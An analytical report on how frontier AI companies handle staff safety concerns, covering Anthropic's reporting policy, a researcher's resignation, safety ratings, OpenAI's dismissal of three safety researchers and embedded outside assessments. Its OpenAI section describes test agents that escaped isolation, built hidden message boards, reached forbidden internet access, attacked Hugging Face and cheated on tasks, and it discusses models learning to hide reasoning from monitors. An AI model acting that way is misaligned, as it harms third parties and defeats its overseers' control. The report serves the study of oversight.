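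This addresses the fear of losing control of a concern, which kept staff quiet in the three teaching hospitals. It should help most with soft intelligence. OpenAI's rule that managers must escalate concerns could have the opposite effect.

Under this rule, if the person the engineer asks promises to look into the concern and then forgets, Anthropic has no report to acknowledge, investigate or answer. The engineer and the listener may each reasonably leave the matter to the other, the first because they think they have done their duty and the second because they assume that anyone seriously worried would have filed a report.

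Handling concerns informally may also hide patterns. If three engineers on different teams each mention that monitoring was off, and each hears that it was a one-off, nobody may notice that it has happened three times, because the formal record would show no reports.

The rule's effect on protection against retaliation is also uncertain. The December version described raising RSP concerns internally as a legally protected activity, and AIWI wanted to clarify the legal basis for that. SB 53 can protect a covered employee who only tells a manager about a catastrophic danger, even if Anthropic doesn't call the conversation a "report". But an employee who has read only the company's policy could easily conclude that such a conversation isn't protected.

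Other organisations have drawn this line differently. Boeing's expert panel wanted the company to record even informal concerns, which would help it spot patterns but turn more conversations into cases. The Safe at Hopkins programme seems to have the best arrangement. Its staff talk a concern over before anyone decides whether to review it, so a nurse doesn't have to judge alone whether it deserves an investigation.

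Anthropic could get most of the same benefit with small changes. Whoever hears an informal concern could end by asking whether the employee wants to file a report, and explain what happens if they don't. That person could also keep a count of concerns by subject, without names. Anthropic could also require them to start an investigation if a concern suggests a serious danger, since the company would then know about the danger even without a formal report.

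### Posting in the chat channel

The employee who described the early system probably wouldn't have used it. They wrote that in practice they would post in whichever internal chat channel seemed most suitable, usually one the whole company could read, and they were confident that colleagues would welcome even grave concerns there. People occasionally did this with questions they just wanted to check. The employee had forgotten the formal system's name and had to look up the link to explain it.

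This anecdote comes from one person who was comfortable discussing their employer's policies in public, so it is weak evidence about nervous new recruits. It also predates much of Anthropic's growth. Still, it is one of the few first-hand descriptions of speaking up informally at a frontier AI company, and it suggests that the formal channel had not discouraged this employee from asking ordinary questions.

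Unlike a confidential report, an open chat channel also lets everybody see how a senior person responds to an awkward question, including when the answer is dismissive. Concerns about secret projects are harder to raise openly because fewer people can read the relevant channels. The employee would raise those in a private channel or write to the team's leader.

### When the policy itself is the problem

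A channel for reporting breaches can't do much to address concerns that the policy itself is too weak. If an engineer reports that Anthropic's safeguards against model theft are inadequate, the officer can check whether they meet the RSP's requirements. If they do, there has been no breach, even if the engineer has a good argument.

The same applies when the company changes the policy. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. The Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to reverse what it called version 3.0's "walk-back" on commitments to pause development. The institute's index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models neared dangerous limits. Some companies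 now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had replaced them.

One argument for such changes is that a framework written in 2023 could not anticipate the models of 2026. Another is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But suppose an Anthropic researcher joined because of the old commitment and thinks the company should have kept it. If they reported the change, the officer would compare the company's conduct with the current policy and correctly find no breach, unless Anthropic had broken its own rules for amending the policy.

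Staff also have to work out which document a concern belongs to. Anthropic describes the RSP as its voluntary safety policy and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53. Breaking a promise in the Frontier Compliance Framework can violate state law, which would give every employee in California some protection for reporting it, but breaking one that appears only in the RSP may not. The December reporting policy did not cover other violations of law, which AIWI says Anthropic handles under policies it had not published. The two frameworks presumably overlap a good deal, but an engineer who sees a colleague skip a test shouldn't have to compare them before deciding where to report it.

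Anthropic does have somewhere to send broader criticism. Anthropic lists three channels for staff with safety concerns:

- an emergency system for incidents that may involve harmful use of its models;
- a general forum for sharing concerns and suggesting safety improvements;
- the anonymous channel for breaches of the RSP.

The forum is the obvious place to argue that the policy is too weak. However, Anthropic describes the RSP channel, not the forum, as anonymous, and it is unclear whether anybody has to answer a forum post.

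### No reports about sabotage

Anthropic has given outsiders one figure on reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's assessment of the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage Anthropic's work or other people's. The review says METR asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about that assessment, and Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or mitigations.

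The answer covers only one subject, so it doesn't give the total number of reports made through the channel, and it is as ambiguous as any other low count. METR wanted to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers to METR's wider list of questions, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By the time METR published its review, it had been able to interview only one employee. That person's account did not substantially differ from the company's, but one interview can't show whether other staff had kept concerns to themselves.

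The review also describes a problem that came to light through METR's questions rather than the reporting channel. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. People read that reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and training pressure on it can teach a model to hide such behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its assessment. The original answer was not necessarily a breach of the RSP, and perhaps nobody at the company had known that it was wrong.

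The February 2026 rule makes an answer of zero reports even harder to interpret, because informal conversations don't count as reports. If Anthropic gave METR the same answer today, staff could still have had any number of informal conversations about sabotage.

AIWI had hoped for better figures. The December policy committed Anthropic to checking compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews, which AIWI considered a first among frontier AI companies. AIWI wanted Anthropic to then publish the kind of results it later asked OpenAI for. Anthropic does not seem to have done so by early December 2026.

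### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The sharpest criticism from an Anthropic employee in 2026 did not concern a breach of the RSP. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, resigned in a series of posts on X. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By 13 September the posts had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

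*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Coxon's argument that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure it operates under. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work. In this account, researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

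In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Leaving early makes it hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic's shares. His short stay also gave him limited time to see how the company handled difficult decisions.

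Two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo, and published a plan to keep building.

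Coxon probably had nothing useful to report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He had no breach to describe, and the company's leaders already knew about the danger he was worried about. Reporting channels work by giving decision-makers information they lack, and NASA's senior managers lacked such information before the Challenger launch. At Anthropic, the disagreement was about whether to continue despite a risk that both sides acknowledged, and an investigator can't settle that by establishing the facts.

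The case also differs from NASA's gradual acceptance of damaged seals because Anthropic's staff still saw the danger as extreme. They had accepted it on the grounds that stopping alone would leave the field to others. Psychological safety would not change that reasoning, and more warnings from staff probably wouldn't either.

The public agreement is a mildly encouraging sign of how freely people can speak at Anthropic, since few companies have a senior employee who will say publicly that his employer has no plan for its most important problem. But Hubinger was senior, and the chief executive turned out to hold a similar view. A junior employee would need more courage to argue against a particular launch. The news reports don't mention whether Coxon had raised his objections internally before he resigned, so the episode is not evidence that an internal channel failed.

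Objections to a company's strategy need to reach someone who can change it. At Anthropic, that means the chief executive, the board, or the Trust that helps choose the board. For these objections, a version of NASA's formal dissent process in which the board replies in writing might work better than a compliance hotline. The board wouldn't have to change the decision, but the directors would have to take responsibility for it. The process might also give dissenters, who are the people most likely to object next time, a reason to stay rather than resign.

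Coxon's concern was about the whole AI race, and only governments can bind competitors to the same limits. Going public reached people with that power, which an internal report could not have done. Fortune reported that Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute and the French non-profit SaferAI both rank Anthropic first among the AI companies they rate. For its July 2026 index, the institute had seven experts grade nine companies on overall safety. It separately scored their whistleblowing policies against 29 criteria. The table's last column gives SaferAI's 2025 ratings of how well companies manage risk.

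| | Overall safety grade, July 2026 | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 5.7 | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 5.6 | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | 22% |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | 18% |

The differences between the top three whistleblowing scores are too small to mean much. The institute averaged the criteria scores within each of five categories and then averaged the category scores. If all 29 criteria counted equally, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each score between 5.8 and 5.9.

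On individual criteria, Anthropic scored 10 for provisions specific to AI, such as protecting people who report breaches of the safety framework, but only 3 for how it investigates reports. It scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. OpenAI got full marks for both, although its deadlines apply only to misconduct reports. The institute gives zero where it has no information, so a company with a low score may have a good procedure that it hasn't disclosed.

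Google's score relies heavily on its answers to the institute's survey, because Google DeepMind has no public policy. Meta told the institute it was developing a confidential procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, has no public policy either, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

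SaferAI's ratings depend even more on what companies write down. No company did better than "weak" in 2025. Google DeepMind scored low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few firm commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all of SaferAI, likewise examined what twelve safety frameworks commit each company to do. Anthropic has rewritten the RSP since SaferAI scored it, so its 35% score is for a framework no longer in force.

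Neither rating measures whether staff speak up. The Future of Life Institute reviews each company's record, including known cases of retaliation, and suggests a good test, which is whether at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its entry for Anthropic lists no such survey, only the company's rejection of non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, its support for SB 53 and the absence of publicly known retaliation. That absence could mean that staff were treated well or that disputes never became public. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work.

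Meta scored 10 out of 10 for training staff to use and run its reporting system, while the other eight companies scored zero. The institute nevertheless concluded that Meta had undermined its own policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

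## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI's written rules for staff who raise concerns scored almost as well as Anthropic's in July 2026. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation organisation OpenAI had invited to investigate a serious incident.

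Formal governance includes both confidentiality rules and access for outside evaluators. The two can conflict, and staff who deal with evaluators have to respect both.

### From the intrusion to the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit security flaws, running them as agents, AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many were trying to cheat on impossible tasks.

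OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The table draws on METR's report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the later letter and press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
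| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal software service |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |
| 29 July–16 August | The METR and Redwood researchers visit OpenAI three times |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports |
| 12 September | Sam Altman promises independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's |
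| 1 October | *The Wall Street Journal* reports the dismissals |
| 8 October | The three researchers publish an open letter |
| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals in a public statement |

### The warning signs in May

Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of the problem about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. When the software service failed in early July, the security team closed a known loophole, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. This happened to wipe the agents' message board, but the people leading the response did not know the board existed or what it meant. The tests therefore resumed, and the agents had built another board by 8 July. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

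The account gives no sign that the team that saw the activity in May was afraid to report it. The team may have told someone who didn't pass the report on, or taken the activity for an odd bug. OpenAI didn't say which in its post, and was still reviewing what happened. If the team didn't recognise the danger, protection from retaliation would have made no difference. Executives did receive the two employees' emails about weak monitoring, but the emails had no apparent effect.

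Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May, but METR's report doesn't include when those researchers found out. The agreed scope of METR's inquiry began on 26 June and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR therefore had no mandate to find out who had noticed what in May, or whom they had told.

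OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. Automated monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the people paged are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. NASA's engineers, by contrast, had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The 30-minute rule is an improvement, but it applies to alerts from software and gives no equivalent power to an engineer who has a bad feeling about a test.

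### OpenAI's account and the researchers' account

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had handled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In its statement of 9 October, the company said that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies" on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

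The researchers deny misconduct, but their circumstances differ. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the inquiry and says that "talking to METR was my job". He says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and that he got the reason only verbally. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department did not remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. They say her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

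Balesni was working with people outside OpenAI on an agreement between companies to keep their models *monitorable*, meaning people can still follow what a model is doing and why. According to the letter, he consulted his managers, discussed the work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

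The three also deny being the source for an article in *The Information* about OpenAI's Astra model, and say the article damaged their own work on monitorability. They mention a rumour about a shared memo to the board, and say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

The accounts conflict most sharply over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that during the Hugging Face inquiry "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be partly right, because a general ban on sharing company secrets can be clear and still leave doubt about what it forbids when an employee's task is to explain the company's models to outsiders.

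Only Korbak's case is about an invited evaluator, so the three dismissals should not all be treated as punishment for talking to METR. Balesni's contacts raise a different question because OpenAI has a stronger reason to keep secrets from other AI companies. Wang's case, as she describes it, has nothing to do with outsiders.

When Forlini wrote on 9 October, OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons for the dismissals. Outsiders therefore can't tell which information the company thinks each person mishandled, which rule they broke, or whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, which also involved a document shared with outsiders, left some of the same questions open.

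### Permission to talk is weaker than protection

OpenAI's policy protects staff who go to government authorities, but that protection doesn't cover talking to METR, an outside evaluator. An employee who talks to METR does so with the company's permission, and the company decides how far that permission extends. California's SB 53 doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators either.

An employee may have a legal right to tell a federal agency that a test was dangerous, but no such right to tell an evaluator working in OpenAI's offices at the company's invitation. OpenAI's ban on retaliation might protect an employee who was raising a concern, but it's less certain to cover one who was only answering questions or handing over data.

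Suppose an evaluator asks an OpenAI contact whether anybody had noticed the agents misbehaving before July. The contact remembers an internal message about it from May, which is outside the agreed period. The contact could answer immediately, which would help the inquiry but might break a rule. They could ask for approval, but that takes time, and METR's first visit was supposed to last only two days. Or they could say the question is out of scope. That answer is safe for the contact and probably looks even safer after the dismissals, and nobody would record it as a withheld concern.

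The published terms mostly concern what evaluators may tell the public. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. For example, METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. OpenAI has also published information about the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly what employees may say to testers in conversation, which is a separate matter.

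OpenAI could edit METR's report, so a frank conversation with METR was less likely to make a secret public. That weakens the case for a severe penalty if METR was the only recipient of the information. OpenAI still had an interest in secrecy, because METR also assesses Anthropic, and METR's researchers would remember what they had heard even if OpenAI redacted it from the report.

OpenAI also has a reasonable argument for enforcing its rules. If executives think that staff ignore confidentiality around visitors, they'll be less willing to let visitors in. But evaluators depend on staff who can speak freely. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom it called forthcoming. It also began with about 285 agent transcripts and pointed out their limitations. OpenAI then invited it back and shared more, bringing the total to about 1,300, so METR significantly expanded and revised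 its report.

OpenAI benefited as well. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis.

### What other staff could see

OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss all three researchers and still have frightened their colleagues, because colleagues can't read the investigation file. They could see only that three safety researchers had suddenly gone and that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. They had to guess the reason, and their behaviour will depend on what they concluded.

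| What a colleague concludes | What the colleague may stop doing |
|---|---|
| The three broke ordinary rules on secrets | Handling confidential documents carelessly |
| Close contact with outsiders is dangerous | Answering evaluators frankly or sharing drafts |
| Criticism is dangerous | Raising concerns, even with a manager |

The first conclusion would not harm safety. The second would mainly hurt outside evaluation, and only the third would lead staff inside OpenAI to raise fewer concerns informally.

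Korbak and colleagues fear that communications about their dismissal have made former colleagues afraid to speak. In Wang's view, the message to everyone still at OpenAI is that they could be dismissed next if they raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups. The three know these colleagues well, which gives their impression some weight, but they also have a stake in the dispute. Their letter gives no examples of people who kept quiet and no estimate of how many have.

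The letter also doesn't describe any of the three suffering for filing an internal report. Their accounts of their own cases mostly concern contact with outsiders and access to information. That supports the second conclusion in the table better than the third, though frightened colleagues may not distinguish these cases from punishment for internal reporting.

OpenAI staff were fairly outspoken before October. According to the letter, 394 of them had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the pace of AI development. They didn't fall silent immediately after the dismissals either, since Forlini describes an internal debate about the firings the following week. However, discussing a controversy that everyone is discussing takes less courage than being the first to mention a suspicious test result.

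A survey could measure the effect if it asked staff the same questions before and after the dismissals. Evaluators such as METR could also record how many staff agree to an interview, how often they refer a question to a lawyer, and how often they volunteer something they weren't asked about. The nine conversations in the summer of 2026 are a possible baseline, but METR had asked to speak to people who were investigating the incident. Those people were more likely to talk than employees responding to an open call, like the one at Anthropic in 2025. For a fair comparison, evaluators would need to choose interviewees the same way each time.

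OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling staff, in general terms, what kind of sharing had broken the rules and which contacts with evaluators remain welcome. Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit may limit how much it can say about the three researchers, but they don't prevent it from explaining the rule to current staff.

### Assessors who work inside the company

Evaluators may soon spend much more time with staff. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators usually work in a developer's offices, with access to its systems, documents and employees much like an employee's. In the first one, in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The inquiry at OpenAI was the second. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends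 making such assessments continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

Under their proposal, assessors could learn from staff through interviews, questionnaires, meetings and messaging channels. The company would have to give them any further information they asked for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. The nervous contact in the earlier example would then not have to decide alone whether to answer the evaluator, because the company would have to justify withholding the answer.

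The company could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that merely make the company look bad. The assessors would keep editorial control and say whether any deletion affected their conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues also propose requiring a designated senior employee responsible for safety to review the findings and oversee the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Particularly serious concerns would go to a government body if everything else had failed. This could give staff an indirect route to the board, which OpenAI's own policy doesn't clearly offer. An assessor could confirm an employee's suspicion and report it as the assessor's own finding. Some hospital managers similarly raised concerns on behalf of their staff.

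Assessors' findings would go first to OpenAI's head of safety, who told Korbak, by his account, that the company no longer trusted him. An employee who had heard this might hesitate to tell an assessor about a concern. Assessors would need to be able to go straight to the board when a concern involves the head of safety, and to avoid identifying who told them.

Charnock and colleagues want the two sides to agree on access, security and legal protections in advance. The most useful addition for staff would be a waiver like the one American pilots get when they report their own mistakes to NASA. OpenAI could promise in writing not to punish an honest answer to an assessor's question, even if the answer turned out to disclose too much. The promise could exclude deliberate leaks and documents sent to anyone other than the assessor. It would have covered some of what Korbak describes, if his account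 is right, and probably none of what Wang and Balesni describe.

Embedded assessors could also discourage some conversations. At Anthropic, one employee preferred to raise worries in an open chat channel. If an outside evaluator who publishes every quarter can read that channel, some people will post less or move to private messages. Others may welcome a listener who doesn't decide their pay. A company could test this by comparing channels that assessors can read with similar ones they can't.

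Assessors who depend on a company's invitation have their own reasons to be careful. METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies. It was aware that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected some of its editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator in that position may be slow to escalate an awkward remark from a junior employee. A 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, instead requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. A developer can't avoid this audit by withdrawing an invitation, though it presumably still chooses the auditor.
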